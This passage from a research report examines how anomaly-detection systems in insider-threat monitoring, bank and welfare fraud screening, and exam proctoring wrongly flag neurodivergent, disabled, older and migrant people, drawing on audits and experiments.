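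As with activity logs, whether a detector flags an atypical employee depends on what it compares them with. A detector that looks for a change of tone should not flag someone who has always written bluntly. The hybrid system of Kausar and colleagues keeps a profile of each sender's style, but it also compares each email with averages from the archive of the energy company Enron, where the average sentence was 14.6 words long. An employee who always writes four-word sentences would match their own profile but differ from the Enron average in every message. The system also treats unusually uniform sentence lengths as a sign of AI-written text.

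MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, says that language and sentiment analysis have not yet been shown to identify insider threats in advance, and that they flag too much irrelevant content. It accepts their use as evidence of intent once a tip or another indicator has identified a risk. MITRE rejects risk scores based on the "Critical Pathway", a well-known model of how personal vulnerabilities and stress lead people to harm their employers, because nobody has validated the model for prediction.

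MITRE and INSA disagree about whether to search for disengagement at all. MITRE's caution seems better founded. MITRE wants indicators drawn from dozens or hundreds of cases, whereas INSA cites a single incident to support its description of "angry employees" who leak data.

### The state of the field evidence

No employer or agency appears to have published false-positive rates broken down by neurodivergence, disability or length of service for an insider-threat programme in use. Without such figures, nobody can say whether the rates differ between these groups in practice, or by how much.

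The closest evidence comes from a study of neurodiversity in US national security by the research organisation RAND, which used a literature review, interviews and discussions with officials, researchers, advocates and large employers (RAND, 2023). The study's author, Cortney Weinbaum, describes some of the interviews in RAND's *In National Security, Autistic Employees Are in the Closet. Here's Why* (2023). Many of the interviewees contacted the team after hearing about the study, and most were hiding a diagnosis or avoiding getting one.

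Some interviewees with security clearances feared that an investigator would misread their repetitive movements, lack of eye contact or indirect answers as signs of a counterintelligence threat. The researchers found no evidence that clearance investigators or polygraph examiners had access to research or training on how neurodivergent candidates might behave differently. Investigators may therefore be poorly prepared, but the interviews do not show how often they make this mistake. People who volunteer for such interviews may also have had worse experiences than those who don't.

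Research datasets can't fill the gap. Kausar and colleagues list logins, devices, files, web use, email and staff directory data in the synthetic CERT r4.2 benchmark. None of these records includes a diagnosis or disability. Adding a label to the simulated employees would not help much, because the designers would also have to decide how neurodivergent employees behave, which is what the research needs to find out.

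The Los Alamos and Unix masquerader tests used real logs, but the attacks in both involved people using someone else's account. MITRE says such intruders behave differently in monitoring data from employees who misuse their own access. How well a detector catches these intruders is therefore weak evidence of how well it can distinguish a dishonest employee from an unusual one.

### What reviewers add

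A reviewer can find out why something happened, which a score can't show. *A New Approach to Insider Threat Detection & Mitigation for Critical Infrastructure* (Williams, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of Jane, a student who works at a university's research reactor. Her adviser invites her to observe a project in a sensitive area where she has not worked before. She visits several times over a few weeks, always during her normal hours, but neither she nor the adviser tells security. Sensors record her in the new area and her risk rating rises.

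One phone call to the adviser would explain the visits. The reviewer could then record Jane's new role so that nobody has to ask about later visits. Ghantasala and colleagues' login-monitoring framework stores this kind of knowledge about expected activity, such as quarter-end jobs and planned migrations. Such a store works best for events the organisation planned, and is less likely to include an employee's sleep disorder or private arrangement with a manager.

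INSA advises using AI output to support human decisions, not replace them, partly because acting on a false positive can cause legal and reputational harm. Review protects an innocent employee only if the reviewer can obtain the relevant facts and interpret them fairly. When the facts have to come from an interview, the employee's manner may influence the result.

### Experiments on autism and credibility

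*Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility* (Lim, Young and Brewer, 2021) reports the most direct test. The researchers left 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults in a room with an envelope containing $20, told them not to take it, and filmed them truthfully denying that they had. Each of 1,410 people recruited online then watched one video and rated the speaker on either truthfulness or credibility.

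Although every speaker was telling the truth, the autistic speakers scored an average of 0.86 points higher for suspected deception on a scale from 2 to 12 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 1.33). They also scored 2.49 points lower for competence (scale 5 to 35) and 1.91 points lower for character (scale 6 to 42).

None of the behaviours included in the main analysis explained the higher suspicion of the autistic speakers, although the researchers had expected particular behaviours to do so and could not include all of them. The autistic speakers looked away for 35% of the time and the others for 29%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in repetitive movements, literal interpretation, flat expression or one-sided conversation. Some of the gap may come from differences unrelated to autism. The non-autistic speakers were all university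 students, and about half were women, compared with 30% of the autistic speakers.

Experiments with actors avoid this problem because the same person can appear with and without a behaviour. For *Atypical behaviours found in some mental health conditions*, Lim, Young and Brewer (2022) filmed six actors truthfully denying a similar theft, and 392 people rated the videos. The table gives the effect of each behaviour on suspected deception as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

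| Behaviour | Effect on suspected deception (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive movements | 0.70 | 0.24 to 1.15 |
| Long, irrelevant monologue | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.98 |
| Looking away | 0.30 | −0.15 to 0.74 |
| Flat expression | −0.04 | −0.48 to 0.39 |

The first two effects may be overestimates. The experiment was apparently the last of four similar ones in Lim's *The effect of Autism Spectrum Disorder behaviours on perceived deception and credibility* (2020), and their results differed widely. When Lim pooled them, the effects were statistically significant but small. *The Effect of Autistic Behaviors on Evaluations of Deception and Credibility* (2022) describes three further experiments, in which people answered questions about their lives instead of about a theft. Autistic behaviours again made speakers seem more deceptive, but the effects were weak.

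An earlier study by Maras, Crane and others, which Lim and colleagues discuss, found that mock jurors judged autistic and non-autistic witnesses equally credible. Those witnesses recalled a first-aid scene without being questioned and had no obvious reason to lie. Lim and colleagues suggest that these conditions explain the different result. If they are right, a security interview is closer to the theft experiment, because the interviewer already suspects the employee.

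Logos (2020), in *The influence of autistic behaviours on judgments formed in a forensic context*, ran experiments in which an actor played a police suspect. Participants judged the suspect more harshly, and were more likely to return a guilty verdict, when the actor displayed a combination of autistic behaviours. The bias persisted even when participants also had strong evidence of guilt or innocence. Even if a log supports a flagged employee's account, a poor impression at interview may therefore still count against them.

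Innocent autistic people may also give investigators fewer details to check. *Police suspect interviews with autistic adults* reports an experiment in which participants carried out either a crime or an innocent task in a virtual environment and then had a mock police interview. Innocent autistic participants offered an average of 5.7 details that supported their innocence, compared with 6.7 for innocent non-autistic participants (d = −0.83). Autistic participants also found the questions harder and felt more anxious. In a workplace inquiry, the reviewer can make up for missing details by checking tickets, calendars and project records before deciding that an explanation is inadequate.

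All these experiments used volunteers in artificial settings, and most of the judges were members of the public. Trained security staff might do better. However, Lim and colleagues cite surveys in which police and customs officers shared the common belief, unsupported by research on lying, that liars fidget and avoid eye contact.

Training reviewers to recognise autistic behaviour from a checklist may not work well. *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview* (Logos, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 autistic and 41 non-autistic adults on 19 measures of speech and movement. The groups differed overall on a combined test. On individual measures, the autistic adults hesitated for longer, took more phrases literally and, contrary to the researchers' expectation, varied their intonation more, but none of these differences remained significant after correction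 for the number of tests. People varied so much within each group that a reviewer could not reliably tell from someone's manner whether they were autistic.

### Disclosing a diagnosis to explain a flag

An employee could instead tell the reviewer about their diagnosis. In the theft experiment, raters judged the same video again while imagining they had learned that the speaker was autistic. The gap in suspected deception fell from 0.86 points to 0.20 and was no longer statistically significant. Logos also found that a diagnostic label reduced the bias. Norris, Prosser and colleagues (2023) found that disclosure improved ratings of candidates in mock job interviews (*Disclosing an autism diagnosis improves ratings of candidate performance in employment interviews*).

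In the theft experiment, Lim and colleagues gave the autism label to every speaker, including those who weren't autistic, so the smaller gap is between two groups that raters believed to be autistic. The result may not carry over to a real review, where the reviewer would compare an employee who had disclosed a diagnosis with colleagues who hadn't. The autistic speakers still scored 1.57 points lower for competence, so disclosure might reduce suspicion of dishonesty without restoring confidence in the person's work.

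Disclosure also has risks outside the interview. Some service members interviewed by RAND thought a known diagnosis could undo 10 or 20 years of successful promotions. In 2023, Defense Department policy excluded autistic candidates from military service. Civilian applicants to federal jobs could obtain adjustments through a hiring route for disabled people, but they had to declare themselves "severely disabled". Some found this insulting when all they wanted was noise-cancelling headphones or meeting agendas in advance. Some interviewees hid the effects of their condition and went without prescribed medication, which could make their behaviour at work more variable.

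Choosing when to disclose a medical condition is also difficult. An employee who does so before being flagged gives up privacy for a benefit they may never need. If they wait, they may seem to be making excuses, or may never get the chance to explain, because investigators don't always tell people that they are under review. An employer can make this choice easier by accepting a practical explanation, such as "I work better in the evening", without asking for the medical reason.

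### How one flag can lead to another

A flag can affect later flags because designers often leave suspicious events out of the baseline. Ghantasala and colleagues quarantine such events until someone resolves them, and return the ones an expert confirms as benign to the baseline. The rule works well if experts review flags promptly, but a busy team might leave minor ones open for weeks.

Take the employee from the earlier example who moves from a 9 a.m. start to 11 a.m., with a spread of 24 minutes. In a simplified version of this system, the baseline is the average of the past ten working days and the threshold is 3 sigma. The result depends on what happens to the flagged logins:

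- **No quarantine.** The system flags the first four late starts. By the fifth day the average has moved to 9:48, and the flags stop.
- **Quarantine, with review after a week.** The system flags all five late starts in the first week. When the reviewer clears them, the average moves to 10 a.m., the z-score falls to 2.5 and the flags stop.
- **Quarantine, with no review.** The system flags every late start. After two weeks the old 9 a.m. logins have dropped out of the window and all the new ones are in quarantine, so the employee has no usable history.

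In the last case, the framework's shrinkage towards the role's average could make things worse. If quarantined events don't count as history, the system will eventually compare this long-serving employee only with colleagues. If those colleagues start at 9 a.m., the flags will continue indefinitely. The employer could add unresolved events to the baseline after a fixed period, but that would again help patient intruders.

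Past alerts can also change the threshold. Kausar and colleagues give each user a trust score between 0.10 and 0.95, starting at 0.70. For ordinary staff, the threshold for a confirmed alert is

threshold = 4.0 + 1.2 × (trust − 0.5)

which is 4.24 at the start. If an alert turns out to be correct, trust falls by 0.18 and the threshold drops to 4.02. If it turns out to be false, trust rises by 0.05 and the threshold goes up to 4.30. A false flag that a reviewer recognises as false therefore makes the next one slightly less likely.

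The danger is that a reviewer wrongly upholds a false flag. It takes four recognised false alarms to make up for one such mistake. Quiet behaviour doesn't help, because trust did not recover with time in the reported experiments. The simulator also had correct labels for which employees were malicious, while a real company would have to rely on its reviewers, who may have the biases found in the credibility experiments. A single mistake should have a limited effect, because the threshold changes by only about 5% and the system's main version still requires at least two kinds of evidence, but repeated mistakes would add up.

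Reviewers who count flags without asking whether they share a cause can greatly overestimate the risk an employee poses. Suppose five of a company's 10,000 employees are thieves, and an analyst believes that each flag multiplies the odds of guilt by ten. After one flag, the chance that an employee is a thief is about 0.5%. After three independent flags, it is about 33%. But if all three flags come from the same innocent habit, the second and third add almost no information, and the chance is still about 0.5%.

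### Pseudonyms, teams and limits on data

Some products hide the employee's identity during the first review. Microsoft Purview, for example, replaces usernames with pseudonyms by default. This can stop a reviewer from acting on a dislike of the person, or on assumptions based on their name, sex or nationality. But it doesn't change the score, and the reviewer still sees the odd hours or unusual software. Someone with a distinctive pattern may also be easy to identify despite the pseudonym, such as a company's only archivist, who opens 1,000 files a day.

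Pseudonyms can also conceal the facts that would clear an employee. A reviewer who doesn't know whose logins they are reading can't know that the person has an agreement to start late. One solution is to hide the name from the security analyst but show it to someone in the personnel department, who checks for an agreed adjustment or a change of role. The analyst needs to know only whether the behaviour has an explanation, not the diagnosis behind it. Any protection from the pseudonym ends if the case reaches an interview, where the credibility experiments suggest that autistic employees may be at a disadvantage.

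Official guidance also recommends review by people from several disciplines. MeriTalk reports that this was the main recommendation of material CISA published in January 2026. The guidance also stresses confidentiality and legal compliance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks*. INSA suggests involving IT, personnel and compliance staff. MITRE recommends giving equal weight to data scientists, behavioural scientists, cyber engineers, law enforcement and counterintelligence, and says counterintelligence has dominated some programmes.

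A mixed team is more likely to include someone who can suggest an innocent explanation, but neither INSA's list nor MITRE's includes a disability specialist. Neurodivergent reviewers could also help, and RAND notes that some security clearance investigators are neurodivergent. With a larger team, however, more people may learn about an employee's health. No published study appears to have tested whether mixed teams or pseudonyms reduce false positives among atypical employees.

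MITRE's advice to collect only the data a programme needs for its decisions may be the simplest protection. An employer that doesn't score the tone of messages can't flag anyone for writing bluntly. If it later has specific grounds to suspect someone, it can still read the relevant messages for evidence of intent.

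## Fraud detection in payments and welfare

Banks have a good reason to compare customers' spending with their past spending, because a card fraudster is usually a stranger using somebody else's card. A sudden change is some evidence of fraud, and the bank can ask the customer whether they made the payment. Welfare agencies suspect claimants themselves of fraud, and seldom use personal baselines. Yet auditors and journalists have measured wrongful flags more closely in welfare than in banking.

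### Break-point and peer-group analysis

In 2001, the statisticians Richard Bolton and David Hand described two ways to look for card fraud without examples of past fraud. One of them, break-point analysis, looks for a sudden change on a single account. The software keeps a window of the latest payments and compares the newest few with the rest. For a window of 24 payments, of which the last four count as recent, a suitable score is

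t = (recent mean − earlier mean) / (s × √(1/4 + 1/20))

where s is the customer's own standard deviation, pooled from the two parts of the window. The margin therefore widens for people with erratic spending.

Suppose a customer's payments average €30 with a standard deviation of €15, and on a trip abroad they average €90. If the bank flags scores above 3, it will typically flag the third to the eighth payments of the trip. By the ninth, enough payments from the trip have moved into the earlier part of the window to raise its mean and spread, and the flags stop. Ordinary spending soon refills the window after the trip, so the customer's next trip will set off the same flags. A customer with a standard deviation of €60 could typically make the same trip without a flag.

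The window is measured in payments rather than days. After a permanent change, such as a move to a more expensive city, someone who pays for everything by card might make the six flagged payments in a day or two, while someone who uses a card once a week would take six weeks.

The other method, peer-group analysis, compares each account with others that have behaved similarly in the past. In *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*, Weston, Hand and colleagues assume that an account and its peers will continue to move together, and flag an account that departs strongly from the group. Suppose a customer and their peers normally spend €200 a week, but in the week before Christmas the peers average €380 with a standard deviation of €60. If the customer spends €400 that week, they have doubled their usual spending but are only 0.3 standard deviations above their peers.

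Comparing customers with peers who have spent similarly in the past protects them from flags when everyone's spending changes at once. It does much less for a traveller whose peers stayed at home, or for someone who has just had a baby or lost a job, because the software matched the peers to the customer's old spending. The flags may continue until the software selects new peers.

A recent immigrant has too little spending history for the software to fill the baseline window or find similar customers. Their first payments may include a rental deposit, furniture and money sent home, which are large and don't resemble one another. Until the account has enough history, the bank has to rely on general rules or a model trained on other customers.

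### Wrongly declined payments

Banks, like employers, have trouble detecting wrongdoing accurately because it is rare. Fraud affects about one payment in 10,000 in Ireland, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). At that rate, a bank that caught 90% of fraudulent payments and declined only one honest payment in 1,000 would still decline about 11 honest payments for each fraudulent one. The ECB (2025) and the European Banking Authority reported that fraud made up about 0.002% of the value of payments across the European Economic Area in 2024.

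Neither figure shows how many honest payments banks declined. Datos Insights' *The Smart Approval Advantage* puts the worldwide cost of false declines at $213 billion in 2025, but this is a consultancy's estimate and doesn't show which customers were affected. Official figures for wrongful declines seem scarce, and breakdowns by age, nationality or disability even scarcer. Datos Insights recommends giving more weight to each cardholder's history and less to a single threshold for everyone. That should help long-standing customers with regular payments, but it does little for someone whose account is a week old.

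Individual complaints show what a declined payment can be like, but not how common declines are. *Bank entitled to act on suspicion* (Banking Ombudsman Scheme, 2025) describes a New Zealand case in which the owner of a start-up tried to pay for online advertising with a new business card and then with a personal one. Both payments failed, and the bank's employee could not explain why. The ombudsman found that the bank was entitled to act on its suspicion that the attempts were related to a scam. Long-standing customers can have payments declined too. In a case before the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, a customer of about ten years complained that Lloyds Bank regularly declined his debit card at a well-known online retailer.

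The software's design may make such declines harder to explain. Carminati, Maggi and Epifani (2015) noted that almost all existing methods for detecting online-banking fraud were black boxes that gave analysts no justification for a result.

### New customers and the Bank Account Fraud datasets

When someone applies for a bank account online, the bank may know little about them beyond the application, so it has to compare them with other applicants. In *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) created six public datasets for testing how fairly software makes this comparison. They started with eight months of real applications to a large consumer bank and reduced each one to 30 features. To protect the applicants' privacy, they then added random noise and grouped ages and incomes into bands. Finally, they trained a generative model to produce artificial applications with similar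 statistical patterns and used it to create a million for each dataset, of which about 1% are fraudulent.

The researchers trained 100 versions of a common type of fraud model on the first six months of data and tested them on the last two. They set each threshold so that the model flagged 5% of legitimate applications. On the main dataset, the models that caught the most fraud were more than three times as likely to flag a legitimate applicant over 50 as a younger one.

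Applicants over 50 make up 23% of that dataset. With a ratio of 3.3 and an overall false-positive rate of 5%, a model would wrongly flag about 11% of legitimate older applicants and 3% of younger ones. Older applicants would account for about half of the false flags. In this setting, the bank rejects flagged applications.

Older applicants had about twice the fraud rate of younger ones in the original data. Jesus and colleagues suggest that criminals may prefer to impersonate older people because banks offer them larger lines of credit. If so, honest older applicants attract suspicion because criminals impersonate people their age.

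The difference in fraud rates doesn't fully explain the disparity. Many models treated the age groups more equally on a version of the data where both had the same fraud rate, even though the older group was smaller. But when the groups were equal in size and older applicants had about five times the fraud rate of younger ones, the disparity was no worse than on the main dataset. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) investigates such effects by adding artificial biases to more than 500,000 real applications at a large European bank. It looks for the cause of unfairness in how a model and its data interact, not in either alone.

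These datasets can't show whether immigrants or disabled people face the same problem, because they record age, income and employment status but not nationality or disability. One feature counts recent applications from the same postcode, which could make new arrivals in shared housing look suspicious, but nobody can test this without knowing which applicants are new arrivals.

Jesus and colleagues also point out that a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant was honest. The bank therefore can't use false rejections to correct its model, just as an employer can't use unreviewed flags to correct an employee's baseline.

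### Unusual households in Denmark

Of the four welfare systems examined here, Denmark's is the closest to anomaly detection. Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), the authority that pays most benefits, gives extra money to some single pensioners and single parents. It uses a model called "Really Single" to look for claimants who may live with a partner. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) explains that the model repeatedly splits the data, much as an isolation forest does, and flags claimants who look very different from most others. The inputs include the size of the home and the number of people in it. Amnesty expects the model to pick out people who live alone in a large home or with many others in a small one.

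UDK told Amnesty that 54% of the cases its control unit opened in 2023 were legitimate. A detector could guarantee no false positives only by flagging nobody, but Amnesty says UDK must ensure that they do not occur.

The 54% doesn't show which groups the innocent claimants came from, and UDK refused to release the data that Amnesty needed to test for bias. Amnesty therefore relies on evidence about how people live, citing a 2022 study in which 3% of older people from the Danish majority lived in extended families, compared with 14% of older Arabs, 22% of older people from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. A model that looks for unusual households could well flag these groups more often, but the study doesn't show how many of them claimed the single person's supplement or how the model scored them.

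Disability can also make a household look unusual. A man married for 46 years told Amnesty that his municipality had questioned his marital status because his wife lived in a nursing home. He had to sign a letter confirming that they did not intend to separate. Amnesty does not say that an algorithm prompted the inquiry, so the case may show only that officials can have the same narrow idea of a normal couple.

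Any disparity in the model's flags would come mainly from the choice of housing and family indicators and from a method that treats rarity as suspicious. Caseworkers also have wide discretion, because UDK's guidelines say there are "no fixed boundaries" between being single and cohabiting. UDK rejected the finding that its models have built-in discriminatory structures, and said its controls were proportionate and lawful. It was still using them when Amnesty published its report in November 2024.

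The case is good evidence of how comparing people with the wider population can go wrong, but it is less relevant to personal baselines. Comparing people with their own past behaviour would clear those in a long-established three-generation household, but also anyone who had concealed a partner from the start.

### Dutch student grants

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a much simpler system to check whether students receiving the grant for living away from home really did. From 2012 to 2023, it gave higher risk scores to younger students, vocational students and those who lived near their parents. Staff then decided whom to investigate, and inspectors visited students' homes.

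None of the three indicators includes origin, but together they produced higher scores for students with a non-European migration background. An audit covering more than 250,000 students confirmed the disparity and tested whether clustering could find it without data on origin.

The staff also introduced a disparity. Figures on students' origins from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, showed that students of non-European descent received more visits than others even when their risk scores were low, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The education ministry admitted that visits were more likely for students who had a "traditionally non-Dutch-sounding surname" or lived in neighbourhoods where many residents had a migration background, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with 'non-Dutch'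 names targeted* (2024).

In a survey of lawyers, the student had a migrant background in 367 of 376 court cases, or 98% (Erasmus Magazine, *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases*, 2023). This is weaker evidence than the national figures, because only 32 of the 70 lawyers approached shared information, and students who go to court may differ from others whom DUO investigates. DUO also lost about one in four court cases, so home visits did not reliably correct the algorithm's mistakes.

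The education minister withdrew the risk profiles and told DUO to check students at random. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that a review by the consultancy PwC then confirmed indirect discrimination, and that the minister found it worrying that nobody had evaluated the process for so long. The government apologised in 2024.

DUO's scores did not depend on how a student's behaviour changed over time, so they are weak evidence about personal baselines. The inspectors' role is more relevant to workplace monitoring, because the people who choose which flags to pursue could still favour some groups over others even if software scored everyone fairly against their own past.

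### Advances on British benefits

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to check requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Claimants can ask for an advance before their first regular payment. The model scores about a million people a year, according to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Staff review the requests it rates as high risk and decide whether to pay.

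An internal DWP analysis in 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, as Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported. DWP said at the time that it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model referred each group to staff from April 2024 to March 2025, and how often staff then refused the advance. DWP counts a refusal as a correct referral. A figure of 2 means twice the comparison group's rate.

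| Group | Compared with | Referral rate | Share of referrals correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Claimants aged 66 and over had a referral rate 49 times that of the comparison group, but they made up only 0.1% of the data because few people of that age can claim.

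DWP doesn't give false-positive rates, but we can infer something about them from the ratios. If the model refers one group more often than another, and those referrals are less often correct, the first group's rate of wrong referrals must be higher by at least the ratio of the two referral rates. Wrong referrals were therefore at least 2.8 times as common for people aged 55 to 65 as for the comparison group. They were about 2.3 times as common for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, even though referrals were about equally likely to be correct for both groups.

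The figures for couples show a weakness in DWP's method. DWP regards a result as good when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, and for couples both are below 1. But the model referred couples almost as often as single people, while staff confirmed referrals of couples only about a quarter as often as referrals of single people. If more than about 21% of referrals of single people were correct, the model wrongly referred couples more often than single people.

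Contrary to the usual concern, the model referred people who reported an illness much less often than the comparison group. It also wrongly referred them less often, unless nearly 80% of the comparison group's referrals were correct. But reporting an illness isn't the same as being disabled, and DWP could not analyse disability directly because too few referred claimants had answered its equality questions.

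The disparity in referrals came from the model, which referred cases before staff saw them. Staff were not told its risk rating or even that a model had referred the case, although their decisions determined which referrals counted as correct. The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, inspected confidential information and concluded in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor. If so, the model's higher referral rate for non-UK nationals must come from other features that differ between the groups.

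DWP maintains that the model raises minimal concerns of discrimination. It points out that a person always makes the decision, that the typical delay for a wrongly referred claimant is one day, and that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud. DWP nevertheless promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. In August 2026, the IMA decided to take no further action, saying it was satisfied with the safeguards, but its summary gives no new figures on the disparities.

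The model doesn't compare claimants with a personal baseline, and many are new to the benefit and have no past claims. Its results are therefore more relevant to how software treats newcomers than to how it treats people with a long record.

### Parental benefit in Sweden

Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, used machine learning to select parents for investigation when they claimed for time off to care for a sick child. The agency refused to share data on the model, but journalists obtained records from its supervisory body. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model selected 5,082 of them, and the agency chose the other 1,047 at random.

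The random cases make this the most informative of the four audits. They include people the model would never have selected, so the journalists could see how often people in each group made mistakes on their applications and estimate false-positive rates.

| Group | Compared with | Selected by the model | Wrongly selected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Over 1.5 times | Over 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
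| Foreign background | Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No university degree | University degree | 3.3 times | Over 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Below-median income | Above-median income | 3.0 times | Over 3 times | 1.09 times |

Women made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, so a difference in base rates can't explain why the model selected them more often. For the other three groups, the model's selections were slightly more likely to be correct than in the comparison group. Yet people in these groups who had made no mistake were two to three times as likely to face an investigation.

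The model selected only about 0.5% of the 977,730 applicants, or roughly six in every thousand women and four in every thousand men. The data are from 2017 and don't distinguish fraud from honest mistakes.

The model produced the disparity in selection, because investigators became involved only afterwards. The agency did not disclose the model's indicators, so nobody outside it can tell which ones caused the disparity. Past investigators might also have influenced the model if it was trained on their cases, but the agency refused to reveal whether the training data were randomly sampled.

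Försäkringskassan did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It argued that a wrongful selection is no disadvantage because a human investigator makes the final decision, and that its models are more accurate than random selection. But an investigation takes time and can be distressing even if it ends well. The agency's fairness test was also so lenient that, by the journalists' calculation, a model could pass it while selecting nearly four times as many women as men.

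Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) opened an inquiry in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model that summer. IMY then closed the case without ruling on whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The agency told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it had no plans to bring it back, because it now received absence data from employers (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*).

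The agency still uses risk profiles for other benefits. Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026) describes one that compares sick-pay claims with the wages employers report for the same person and period. It also describes a pilot that combines risk profiles with network analysis, aimed at the 8% who account for 80% of deliberate wrongful payments.

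The Swedish results can't show how often personal baselines produce false flags, since there is no evidence that the parental-benefit model used such baselines. But the switch to employers' records suggests a better way to check people who are merely unusual. If someone claims sick pay for a week when their employer reports paying them in full, the two records may conflict, however typical or unusual that person is.

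## Exam proctoring and the detection of AI-written text

Exam proctoring software usually compares students with fixed rules or with their classmates, so it does not take into account that a particular student rocks or has tics in every exam. Researchers have measured how flags differ by race, skin tone and sex, but apparently nobody has published flag rates by disability. The most direct test of a neurodivergent group used software that tries to detect AI-written text, not proctoring software.

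### What each product compares

Respondus Monitor uses fixed rules. According to Respondus, it raises a flag when it can't find the student in the webcam video for a period, when a second or different face appears, or when the student tries to switch to another application. It combines the flags into a "review priority" of low, medium or high. The check for a different person does use a baseline from the student, but only their face at the start of the same exam.

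The instructor chooses how sensitive the software is. The strict setting adds a flag for a partly hidden face, while the relaxed setting mainly checks that somebody is in the frame. Instructors can change the setting after the exam, and Respondus says the software then immediately re-ranks the students. A student's priority can therefore change without any new evidence about what they did.

Proctorio combines fixed rules with peer comparison. Its "metrics" include sound, head and eye movement, copying and pasting, extra faces and leaving the room, and the instructor sets how much each one counts. Its "abnormalities" are statistically significant differences between one student and the rest of the class, according to Temple University's *Proctorio Best Practices and Recommended Settings* (2021). According to guidance from TalTech, an Estonian university, the software calculates the baseline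 for this comparison from all test takers when there are enough of them.

Less is public about two other products, Honorlock and ExamSoft. The table's information on Honorlock comes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Honorlock* guidance, updated in December 2025, and its information on ExamSoft comes from violation notices quoted by EFF, a US digital-rights group.

| Product | Examples of what can lead to a flag | Compared with |
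|---|---|---|
| Respondus Monitor | Missing face, second face, switching applications | Fixed rules |
| Proctorio | Sound, head and eye movement, leaving the room, time taken | Fixed rules and the class average |
| Honorlock | Face not clearly visible, poor scan of the room | Apparently fixed rules |
| ExamSoft | Eyes out of view, no sound, leaving the webcam's view | Fixed rules, judging by the notices |

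Comparing students with their class can disadvantage those who have extra time because of a disability. According to *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, by Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, the software's default settings compare students with their class on exam duration, start time and end time, but not on movement or sound. Suppose classmates take 50 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of six, and a student with 50% extra time takes 80. That is five standard deviations above the average, and the approved extra time could produce two abnormalities, one for duration and one for end time. This is an inference from the settings, and Proctorio may allow for extra time.

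### How disabilities can trigger the rules

Some autistic people and people with ADHD stim (make repeated movements or sounds), often to cope with stress or to concentrate. Whether this triggers a flag depends on the product. A student who rocks but keeps their face in view may not trigger any of Respondus Monitor's listed flags, whereas Proctorio measures head and eye movement directly. The table lists other ways a disability or an adjustment for it could trigger a rule.

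| Behaviour or adjustment | Possible trigger |
|---|---|
| Motor tics or stimming | Head and eye movement, or a face that leaves the frame |
| Vocal tics or reading questions aloud | Sound, or a ban on talking |
| Screen reader or dictation software | Bans on headphones, talking or other software |
| Leaning in to read small text | A face partly out of view |
| Taking medication or using the toilet | An empty frame |
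| Checking a medical device or phone | Looking away, or a banned object |

Several of these examples come from universities or students. The University of Wisconsin–Madison warns instructors that adjustments may lead to extra flags in Honorlock, for instance when a student leaves their seat to use a medical device. Healthy Debate (2021), a Canadian health publication, describes students whose disabilities cause involuntary movements or require them to check their phones often.

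An adjustment that an instructor approves in advance helps only if whoever handles the flags knows about it. Government Technology's *Virtual Testing Puts Disabled Students at a Disadvantage* describes Courtney Bergan, who had permission to take breaks for food, medication and the toilet during a law-school admission test. The remote proctor told her she could not use the toilet and had to stay in view while taking her medication. The article covers a report in which the Center for Democracy & Technology asserts that disabled students are more likely to be flagged. The reasoning is plausible, but the article gives no flag rates to support it.

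### Flags by skin tone, race and sex

The best measurements of unequal flagging come from the University of Louisville. In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022) examined Respondus Monitor's output for about 357 students on one exam in each of four science courses. They sorted the students into three groups by skin tone, using photographs taken at the start of the exam.

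| Average per student | Darker skin (41) | Medium skin (187) | Lighter skin (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Share of exam with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

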